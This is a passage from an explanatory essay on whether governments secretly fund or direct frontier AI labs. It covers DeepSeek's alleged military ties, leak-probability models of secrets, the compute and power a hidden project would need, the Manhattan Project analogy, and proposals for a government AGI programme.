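The procurement records are the best public evidence. They document military use of DeepSeek's models but not the company's active cooperation, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights and China's army can download and use them without the company's help or knowledge. The claim that DeepSeek actively cooperated rests largely on the word of the official, who is unnamed, works for a rival government and did not publish the proof. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek would be doing for China's army roughly what OpenAI and Google do for the Pentagon, but without announcing it.

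We can learn little about whether officials direct DeepSeek from the size of the state's shareholding. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work when asked and to keep that work secret. Officials can also make requests informally by telephone. Liang would presumably have found such requests difficult to refuse after he met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a televised meeting with President Xi Jinping the following month.

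Some news reports describe specific government interference in DeepSeek. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees could not travel abroad freely, and that provincial officials were screening investors who wanted to meet the company. In August the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The push to use Huawei chips is the clearest case, because it concerns how DeepSeek would build its main product and the government did not announce it.

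DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to try Huawei's chips, because American export controls could cut off its supply of Nvidia's at any time. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, but this alone doesn't show whether the company was obeying officials or protecting its chip supply.

Respected newspapers, citing unnamed sources, have partly documented hidden state direction of DeepSeek. Their reports describe pressure over chips, travel and investors rather than control of every model. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for that work. Officials could evidently persuade the company to try Huawei's chips, but they did not stop it from switching back when the attempt failed.

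## How much should the lack of disclosed evidence count?

No public document or witness account shows an agency secretly paying for a frontier lab's models. How much this lack of evidence counts depends on how likely such payments would be to leave a trace. Large-scale funding would be hard to hide, so the lack of evidence counts heavily against it, but small payments could have gone unnoticed.

### A worked example

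This table compares three possibilities for a lab: an agency secretly covers a large part of its costs, an agency secretly pays it small amounts, or neither. The starting probabilities and the chances that no evidence would be disclosed in each case are made-up numbers to show the method, not estimates.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Chance of no public trace | Product | Probability after silence |
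|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large covert funding | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | about 0.5% |
| Small covert payments | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 | about 17% |
| No covert funding | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | about 82% |

The reader multiplies each starting probability by the chance that nothing would have come out, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.915. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The lack of disclosed evidence makes large funding about one-ninth as likely as before, but small payments remain almost as likely.

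The answer depends on how likely a large scheme would be to stay hidden. If it had an even chance, its probability would fall only to 2.7%. The starting probabilities matter too. Someone who began with 50% on large funding, 20% on small payments and 30% on neither would still give large funding about 10% after the same lack of disclosed evidence. Two people can therefore agree on what has been disclosed and still disagree about how likely covert funding is.

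The lack of disclosed evidence is also easy to overrate. It counts for little where nobody could check, as with the terms of the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts before The Intercept obtained them. Finding no trace of a contract in three public records is hardly stronger evidence against it than finding none in one, because classification alone can keep a contract out of all three.

### How long do large secrets last?

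People often dismiss claims of a secret by saying that someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. He treated leaks as rare, independent events and assumed that a single leak from an insider would expose the secret. If N people know it and each has a probability p of leaking it in any year, the chance L that it comes out within t years is:

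L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here φ is the chance that at least one person leaks in a given year. Grimes used it as the average number of leaks per year.

Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. PRISM gave the lowest rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a rate about 60 times higher. Grimes chose the lowest rate to be generous to conspirators. His PRISM estimate assumes that all 30,000 NSA employees knew the secret and that the programme had at least an even chance of exposure within the six years it lasted.

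At 4 in a million, 1,000 insiders give a φ of about 0.004 a year, or 0.02 over five years, so the chance of exposure in that time is about 2%. With 100,000 insiders, φ is about 0.33 a year, or 1.65 over five years, and the chance is about 81%. Many of the suspected arrangements at AI labs would be less than five years old. Even a secret with 100,000 insiders would have a slightly better than even chance of surviving two years.

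The original paper contained a mathematical error. Grimes also modelled secrets whose insiders gradually die or leave, and for these he multiplied the whole period by the leak rate at its end, when he should have added up the changing rate over time. In one of his examples, the probability that a secret had come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell, as if people could forget what they had read in the newspaper. A reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed this out three days after publication. In March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time:

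L = 1 − e^(−∫φ dt)

Grimes used the corrected form in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The correction doesn't change the 2% and 81% figures, because they are based on a constant number of insiders.

Even after the correction, the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. That limit would apply even to a secret known to every adult in America. For 100,000 people the distortion is small. Allowing for several of them to leak in the same year would raise the five-year chance of exposure from 81% to 86%.

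The leak rate is a bigger problem, and critics disagree about whether it is too high or too low. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, which would make the rate too high. He also thinks the three cases have too little in common to support a general rule. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, finds the rate absurdly low given how much people gossip. He blames inflated headcounts. The 30,000 people said to have known about PRISM would include the NSA's janitors, and the true number might have been in the hundreds or even tens.

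If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives a leak rate 100 times higher, about 4 in 10,000. A secret with 1,000 insiders would then have an 81% chance of coming out within five years, instead of 2%. Grimes's model can therefore support the conclusion that a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would probably leak or that it would probably stay hidden, depending on how many people knew about PRISM, which nobody knows.

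The model is more useful at the extremes. A secret that 100,000 people fully understand is unlikely to last, while one shared by ten people has only about a 2% chance of coming out in five years, even at the higher rate. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that "someone would have talked" cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Crypto AG fits this description well, since only a few managers knew who really owned it.

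A leak also has to convince people. Hagen notes that confessions and rumours often circulate for years without changing the accepted account, partly because so many are false. Cryptographers warned about RSA's toolkit six years before the report of the NSA's payment.

### Do agencies have better models than the labs?

People discussing AI online regularly claim that the US government has secret models more powerful than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic. People who work in the field mostly reject this. They argue that nobody could hide that much computing or hire that much talent unnoticed, and that the claim always seems to be secondhand. The NSA once had a long lead in cryptography, but that was its speciality, and it had far more money than anyone else and first pick of the experts. Companies now lead in most kinds of computing.

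Believers reply that AGI would give its owner such an advantage that no competent security agency could have ignored it. This gives agencies a motive, but it is not evidence that they have succeeded. Believers add that the army hid the atomic bomb project from almost all of Congress, and that what looks like private work at the labs may secretly be part of a government effort. This last claim replaces the idea of a separate government model with secret direction of the labs.

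A secret lead in AI was much more believable in 2023 than it is now, because a hidden project would now have to be far larger, and so more visible, to match a leading lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A hidden site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would have matched all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 was its best model, but would have had only about 6% as much as OpenAI two years later.

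An agency would not need to match the whole 1.7 million, because OpenAI uses many of its chips to serve customers. xAI mostly relied on two sites in Memphis with about 550,000 between them at the end of 2025. A serious secret competitor would probably have needed about half a million by then. It might have needed fewer if its researchers had found a much more efficient way to train models, but they would have needed compute for the experiments to find it.

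### Power, heat and buildings

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Half a million would need about 650 megawatts, well over half the output of a large nuclear reactor, though newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the site must release. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large commercial data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment, together with building permits and other public records.

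*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes similar ways to find data centres that a country has not declared under a treaty. Inspectors could look for heat with infrared cameras, study electricity use and search customs data for shipments of parts. They could also hear from employees, contractors or local residents.

A determined government could avoid some of these methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military site could generate a lot of power without drawing on the public grid. The government could put the chips underground and pass the digging off as mining, or put them under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds an underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents technically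 feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Such a site would be very hard to find once built, but its construction would be easier to spot, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a site of this size would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can rule out a hidden one with full confidence. A site five times as large would presumably be much harder to hide.

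These proposals assume that one country is checking on another. A US agency hiding a project from its own public would have some advantages, since it controls restricted land and people expect its buildings to be secret. The NSA's data centre in Utah was reportedly designed for 65 megawatts, enough for about 50,000 H100s, and no outsider can see what its computers are doing. But the press wrote about the building before it opened, and a site ten times as large would have attracted more attention. China would also have the satellites and a strong motive to look for such a site, although it might not disclose what it found.

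### Chips, money and people

Even if an agency could build an unusual site in secret, it would still have to get its chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace all but about a million of the other 4.5 million.

That limit is fairly loose. Anthropic had roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing chips could in theory supply a secret lab of about the same size, but only if the agency had nearly all of them. Small companies, universities and smugglers must have many of them, so the largest hidden cluster probably has far fewer than a million H100-equivalents.

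The cost of a covert frontier AI project would be noticeable even inside a secret budget. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a project of the same size would cost about $18 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the two US intelligence budgets combined. A project without customers would cost less, but even at a third of that price, some members of Congress would have to know about it.

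A project would also need some of the few people who know how to train the largest models, and colleagues and journalists follow their careers closely. When Meta recruited for its new lab in 2025, the press covered individual job offers, and Epoch AI recalls that Mark Zuckerberg delivered soup to some researchers in person. If a few dozen well-known scientists had stopped publishing and left for unnamed employers, somebody would probably have written about it. An agency could recruit less prominent people or new graduates, but it would then be trying to overtake the labs with a less experienced team.

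None of these traces would be certain to appear. But a project ahead of the labs would have to avoid leaving any of them, while needing more chips, power and staff each year to stay ahead. The absence of any disclosed traces is therefore good evidence against a separate government project on that scale.

### What officials say about the gap

Official statements also suggest that agencies are behind. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on the government's access to the best models. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises one of the memorandum's aims as closing the "capability gap between public and national security access to frontier models", and calls this a "tacit admission" that classification and slow purchasing have left the armed forces behind the commercial market. It also lists plans for high-security AI computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts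 whom agencies could call on. Agencies that already had their own leading lab would have less need of either.

The gap in access does not rule out a secret model, because most officials could lack good models while a small group secretly had a better one. The memorandum's drafters might not have known about it, or might have written the same words to protect the secret. According to the journal, the policy also lets agencies develop their own systems where commercial products fall short, so some government models surely exist.

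Nguyen, the former NSA official who thinks the government cannot replicate the labs' technology, also wrote in his article with Horowitz that the security agencies no longer control it, "even where it remains ahead". He did not explain the qualification. He may have meant that the United States is ahead of China, or that agencies are ahead in certain uses, such as analysing intercepted signals. He was probably not hinting at a secret frontier model, since he argues that the government cannot build one.

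The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos also suggests that the agency has no better model of its own. According to Small Wars Journal, it has an arrangement to bring the company's engineers into its work. The agency could be doing both to hide a better model, but that would be expensive and would let outsiders see how it works.

### A test case from 2019

US intelligence agencies have used new AI without the public hearing about it. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, revealed that a small Silicon Valley contractor, Rhombus Power, had used generative AI for them in 2019 in Sable Spear, an operation investigating Chinese companies that trafficked fentanyl. The software summarised evidence for possible criminal cases. Compared with human analysts working alone, the operation as a whole identified twice as many companies and 400% more people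 engaged in illegal or suspicious trade.

Someone who concluded in 2022 that agencies were not using generative AI, because nobody had reported it, would have been wrong. But the case is a poor precedent for a secret lead over the labs. The operation used mostly internet data, and officials publicly praised its results and shared them with Beijing. Only the role of generative AI went unreported, possibly because nobody asked. OpenAI had also published its GPT-2 language model in 2019, so software that wrote text was not a government secret. Nothing in Bajak's account suggests that Rhombus had a better model than those of the leading research groups at the time.

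The same article contains stronger evidence that agencies were behind the public in access to AI models. In May 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot for unclassified information that ran on several companies' models. The CIA was trying all the major models because they kept overtaking each other. Microsoft had just begun to offer GPT-4 for top-secret networks, 14 months after its release to ChatGPT subscribers, and the service still needed approval for classified work.

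The CIA's chief technology officer would not say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks, and Bajak wrote that most of the intelligence agencies' experiments were secret. Any secret government lead is most likely to be in specialised work. In December 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, asked companies for a new type of model because existing ones could not handle basic geography. Such a model might well be the best in the world at interpreting satellite photographs, and it would need far less compute than a general-purpose one.

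### What silence cannot rule out

The labs have models that the public does not know about. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. An official who tried it in between would have used a better model than anyone could buy, although OpenAI's own staff had it too. The early-access order of June 2026 makes such early use more common. Agencies may also have versions of the labs' models that refuse fewer requests. So officials quite likely sometimes use better AI than the public can, although this does not put the government ahead of the labs. That access may explain the rumours of secret government models.

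A secret project could also avoid most of the physical traces by sharing a commercial data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) warns that an owner could hide chips "in plain sight" in a server room that inspectors already know about. Evading satellites this way would be even easier, because satellite images don't show what a chip is computing. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of those would have nearly matched the computing power of xAI's two Memphis sites, and using them would have required no new building or power line.

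This is the best reply to the argument from power and heat, and it makes a hidden project much more plausible than a secret desert laboratory would be. But someone at Google would have to know that half a million chips were unavailable to other customers. Chips were also scarce in 2026, when rental prices rose by about 30%. The agency would still need researchers, and it would have to pay Google or persuade the company to give up billions of dollars in revenue.

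Officials can secretly direct a lab without providing chips or money. If an official privately asked a chief executive to delay a model, perhaps only five people would ever know, so the lack of disclosed evidence is almost no evidence that this hasn't happened. Open disputes with the government, such as Anthropic's, are a better guide, though we can learn little from them about requests that a lab was happy to accept.

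The absence of leaks about small payments, early access and private requests should barely change anyone's opinion on whether they have happened. The better reason to doubt them is that the evidence in favour is weak.

### Observations that should change a reader's mind

The most direct proof would be a payment record, an official order or a feat beyond any lab's ability. Two less obvious discoveries would also make a secret government project much more likely:

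- **Missing researchers.** Dozens of experienced model trainers leave the labs within a year or two and do not say where they are going. One or two departures would mean very little.
- **Unexplained capacity.** A site on government land draws several hundred megawatts and nobody will say what it is for, or a cloud company buys far more chips than its known customers could use.

Other findings would make secret involvement less likely:

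- **A better chip count.** Researchers trace all but 100,000 or so of the world's advanced AI chips to known owners. That would leave too few for a separate government lab at the frontier, though not for one that borrowed a cloud company's chips.
- **Audited government revenue at OpenAI.** A prospectus that put it at a small share of sales, as Anthropic's did, would make large payments under an agency's own name very unlikely, though not payments through a front company.
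- **Ordinary prices on classified networks.** If the 2026 contracts came out and agencies were paying roughly what other large customers pay, those contracts could not be hiding a subsidy.
- **Continued dependence.** Agencies keep buying each new model from the labs, and keep asking for it before its release, even when a dispute with the supplier makes this embarrassing.

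## How was the Manhattan Project run, and how closely does AI resemble it?

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. People who suspect that an agency is hiding an advanced AI lab cite it to show that a government can keep a huge secret, while those who want the government to build AGI cite it to show what a state can achieve in a few years. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, accounted for only about 4% of the project's cost, although both groups tend to picture the project as a few brilliant physicists working there.

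### The army and its contractors

In 1939 physicists began to warn that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President Franklin Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an American bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Between the two approvals, the Army Corps of Engineers took on the job and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, named after its first headquarters in New York. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942. The army tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945 and dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August. Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the work.

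Groves hired companies to build and run most of the plants, but the government owned them, along with the materials and the bombs. DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Chrysler made equipment for one of them. Private firms also managed the secret towns where the workers lived, the largest of which had about 75,000 people by 1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

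CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* credits the army with having "created and secured the space" in which scientists could build the bomb. Most of the people on the project were not scientists, though. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) cites an army personnel report showing that the workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 in mid-1944. Only a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos and related sites. Turnover was very high, at about 20% a month among Hanford's construction workers, so Wellerstein estimates that half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the project before the war ended.

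### Where the money went

The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. The original estimate, which ran only to 1944, was $148 million. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the $1.9 billion that the army had spent by the end of 1945:

| Site or activity | Purpose | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 21% |
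| Special materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | 4% |
| Other research | Work at universities and companies | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water | Administration, and a backup material for the reactors | 3% |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. Nobody knew at first which way of making it would work, so the army paid for several at once. Oak Ridge had three kinds of enrichment plant, and the two largest cost about half a billion dollars each.

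Wellerstein (2013) concludes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that building the bomb was arguably more a matter of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress much the same in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Germany's physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building the factories it needed. The Americans therefore had little competition, although they could not be sure of this at the time.

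### How well the secrecy held

Congress funded the bomb without being given an explanation. The secretary of war discouraged members who asked about the project from pressing their questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave his officials essentially a "blank check". Today, the rules on notifying Congress about special access programmes would forbid this.

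Most of the workers did not know what they were making, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Newspapers generally followed a voluntary wartime code that asked them not to write about such work. The worst lapse came in March 1944, a year and a half before the army used the bomb. The Cleveland Press published an article about Los Alamos, a "forbidden city" that its reporter John Raper had come across on holiday in New Mexico.

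The head of wartime censorship nevertheless called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. The official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Many of the leaks were careless rather than hostile, as when a contractor left a classified file at a New York railway station.

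Security officers missed the people who did the most damage. Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF* notes that the Soviet spies Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and Ted Hall went unsuspected during the project, and that the truth about Hall took more than 50 years to come out. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of the American plutonium design.

This record only weakly supports the idea that an agency could hide a leading AI lab. The army kept most of the public ignorant of the project for about three years, but it had help from a cooperative press and workers who wanted to win a war. A peacetime agency could still tell most of its staff very little, though it could not expect newspapers to stay quiet. A programme meant to keep AI from China would have a different problem, because the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the foreign government most interested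 in them.

### Spending then and now

The Manhattan Project cost roughly $33 billion in 2026 prices. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend as much as the Manhattan Project cost every 17 days.

Adjusting for inflation makes the project look smaller than it was, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. At its peak the project took 0.4% of GDP. The same share of 2026 GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, would be about $130 billion a year (Lawfare puts it at $100 billion). The four companies' planned spending comes to about 2.3% of GDP, nearly six times the project's peak share. Some of that money will be spent abroad or on things other than AI, but even a quarter of it would exceed the project's peak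 share.

A government that spent the same share of national income on AI as it once did on the bomb would still spend far less than private industry does. In the 1940s no company would have paid for Oak Ridge, because the government was the only buyer for enriched uranium.

### A bomb and a general-purpose product

The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, to build an atomic bomb, and the test in July 1945 left no doubt that it had succeeded. AGI is a less clear goal because experts disagree about what would count as AGI, and a lab that met one definition would probably carry on towards the next. A government programme could choose a narrower target, such as a model that finds flaws in an adversary's software, but that would be much less ambitious than what its supporters usually want.

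Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, whereas taxpayers paid for the bomb. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* treats this as the crucial difference because the government started the bomb project, oversaw it and understood the science. A South China Morning Post writer makes a similar complaint about the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's AI programme for science, saying the United States has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant".

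The Manhattan Project built the bomb for one customer, the government, whereas frontier labs sell to millions of customers, most of them outside government. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project with other programmes when writing about energy policy, and its findings about energy fit AI rather well. Since the 1970s the government has spent more on energy research than on the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but has achieved less. The Service points out that energy research had several conflicting goals and that its results had to succeed in a market. Both are also true of AI, although the labs have already found many buyers.

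The physical side of the comparison is closer. Both efforts depend on expensive plants that produce something scarce, fissile material or compute. Governments can try to track advanced chips as they do uranium. But a bomb consumes its fissile material, while copying a model's weights uses up nothing. Soviet spies stole designs, but the Soviet Union still needed about 600,000 people to make its own bomb, according to one estimate Wellerstein has seen. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

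Secrecy began earlier in the development of the bomb than in AI. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the chemists who discovered plutonium in California sent two letters about it to a journal, which did not print the details until after the war. AI researchers published most of the methods behind today's models, and DeepSeek still publishes its weights. The difference is limited, though, because physicists around the world already knew the basic science of the bomb, and the army's most valuable secrets were about chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. American labs also guard the practical details of training a large model.

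### What the critics object to

Adam Tooze, an economic historian, argued in the Financial Times in October 2026 that AI differs from the bomb mainly in its political economy. In his newsletter piece *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he blames "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" for today's dangerous technologies. He also cites a colleague's observation that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This is probably his most useful point for programme design, because Groves could close a plant that was no longer useful, but a president who slowed AI development would hurt millions of people's savings.

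Tooze also criticises the comparison for being comforting. He argues that it is both dramatic and reassuring, because the wartime project put great scientists to work on defeating fascism and the right side won. He thinks the hydrogen bomb of the 1950s is a better match for the catastrophes that Silicon Valley now discusses. He acknowledges that private contractors profited greatly from the nuclear arms race and lobbied for continued funding, so the profit motive is not entirely new.

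Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, says nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one of them helpful. Just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, the head of a frontier lab can decide almost alone to release a model that other people might use to do great harm. She concludes that the government needs time to deal with the risks, which is nearly the opposite of what people usually mean when they call for a Manhattan Project.

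Other critics object to the wartime language. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* points out that the army built the bomb during a war Congress had declared, whereas the United States has defined the AI race for itself. A Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in Romanian by Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, argues that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to convince the public that the danger is real.

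Defenders of the analogy can reply that it is about urgency and stakes, and that nobody means to copy Groves's organisation. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that the order creating the Genesis Mission calls the task comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. This reply justifies the comparison as a slogan, but it doesn't justify proposals that borrow the project's secrecy or central command, because those features suited a single weapon with a single buyer. Even the urgency needs a separate argument, because Germany turned out to be far behind.

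The usual alternative comparison is the Apollo programme. Its spending also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but it lasted 14 years, cost more than four times as much after inflation, and was a civilian programme that Congress funded openly. An AI programme on this model would be easier to supervise. But Apollo also had a clear goal and a single customer, so in those respects it is no closer to AI than the Manhattan Project is.

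### How often has the government controlled major inventions?

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing are famous partly because they were unusual. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* lists electricity, steel and computing among the technologies that armies depend on but private companies mostly developed and still run.

One forecaster tried to quantify this using a list of important technologies from 1880 to 2023 that the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled. The list was meant to contain inventions comparable to AGI, such as general-purpose technologies with effects across the economy. The forecaster counted the US government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Some inventions had several developers and could count as partly government-controlled. The electronic computer, for example, counted as one-third.

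| Group of technologies | Cases | Under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 38% |
| Low to medium cost | 19.5 | 24% |

"High cost" means the final developer spent the equivalent of at least a billion dollars today, measured as a share of GDP. Frontier AI belongs in this group, but the 38% comes from only three of eight cases. If the forecaster had classified one case differently, the figure would have been 25% or 50%.

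The list is also questionable. It includes nanotechnology, a whole field, alongside a single technique for altering viruses, and it omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The choice of date matters too, because a government may ignore an invention at first and take charge once it becomes useful. The averages also leave out what we know about AI, most importantly that private companies are already well ahead. The figures show that government control would not be extraordinary, but they are too rough to use as a forecast.

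### Is AGI one large project away?

Money helps only when a field is ready to use it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that the United States would probably not have had a bomb by 1935 even if it had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, because nobody knew what to build. By 1942 physicists could divide the work into separate problems, such as enrichment and metallurgy, and give each to a different team.

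They call this later stage a "runway": the main theoretical discoveries are complete, and a massive engineering effort could finish the job within a few years. They suggest six signs that AI has reached it:

- Researchers agree on a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI.
- They can predict how much progress a given amount of compute, data or time will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent.
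- Teams can try several approaches at once.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Labs and governments start to act as if AGI were within reach.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI was probably not there yet, partly because no lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They also assumed that the private sector couldn't fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Both points are now out of date, given how much Anthropic alone has raised. The third sign has also strengthened, given how much of their money the labs spend on compute.

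The first sign is still missing, because there is no agreed list of what remains to be solved. The labs' fundraising is also ambiguous. They may be raising money because they can see a path to AGI, or because customers will pay for the models they already have. Governments can also misjudge how close they are. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme that aimed at something like AGI decades too early.

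Levin and Maas worried most about what a government would do once it believed it was on the runway. It would assume that its rivals could see the same opportunity, and it might start a crash programme before it was sure. One warning sign, they wrote, would be a government "pouring opaque funding into new private-sector partnerships". The Pentagon has not published the prices of its 2026 agreements with eight technology companies, so the agreements fit that description, but almost any large purchase of software for classified networks would too.

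## Who has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and has the US government started one?

Levin and Maas worried in 2020 that a government might start a crash programme once it believed AGI was within reach. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have one by 2027 or 2028. A congressional commission and a Washington think tank proposed their own versions over the next seven months. Officials often compared AI to the atomic bomb project, but by December 2026 the government had not announced a programme to build AGI.

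### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In his book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2027. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind this date needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* forecasts a state project in one chapter, *IV. The Project*. In this scenario, fast-growing AI revenues and some frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, convince scientists and officials that AGI is near. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress start to ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. The leading Western labs then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips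 and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner thought the government would act late and clumsily, as it had with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and more than two years passed before the full effort began. Aschenbrenner also cites the spring of 2020, when Congress was nearly indifferent to Covid but within weeks was spending more than 10% of GDP on it. These precedents make his forecast hard to test before 2028, because a government that seems uninterested could still be about to act.

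Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", yet most of the chapter argues that the country needs such a project. He thinks private companies can't protect their model weights from Chinese spies and that competition would push them to neglect safety. He also thinks no chief executive should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Even if he is right, that doesn't mean the government will take over. Officials who take AI seriously may still prefer to buy it from competing companies, as they have so far.

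Aschenbrenner was also flexible about what would count as a government project. He did not expect the military to employ the researchers directly, and thought the labs might become defence contractors like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or enter a joint venture with cloud companies and the state. On the loosest reading, the Pentagon's 2026 agreements to run commercial models on classified networks already partly qualify. His specific predictions are a better test. The labs have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions, and no group of leading researchers is known to have moved to a secure site. His predictions about warning signs were more accurate, since the NSA reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But after Mythos appeared, the government set up a voluntary testing scheme and left the labs in private hands.

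### Two proposals to Washington

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on relations with China. The commission published its annual report on 19 November 2024 with 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. In the first, it asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a post in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, reproduces the text and says the recommendation immediately drew AI policy researchers' attention.

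The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", which would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part sounds more like superintelligence. The report asked for two specific measures:

- **Multiyear contracts.** Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.
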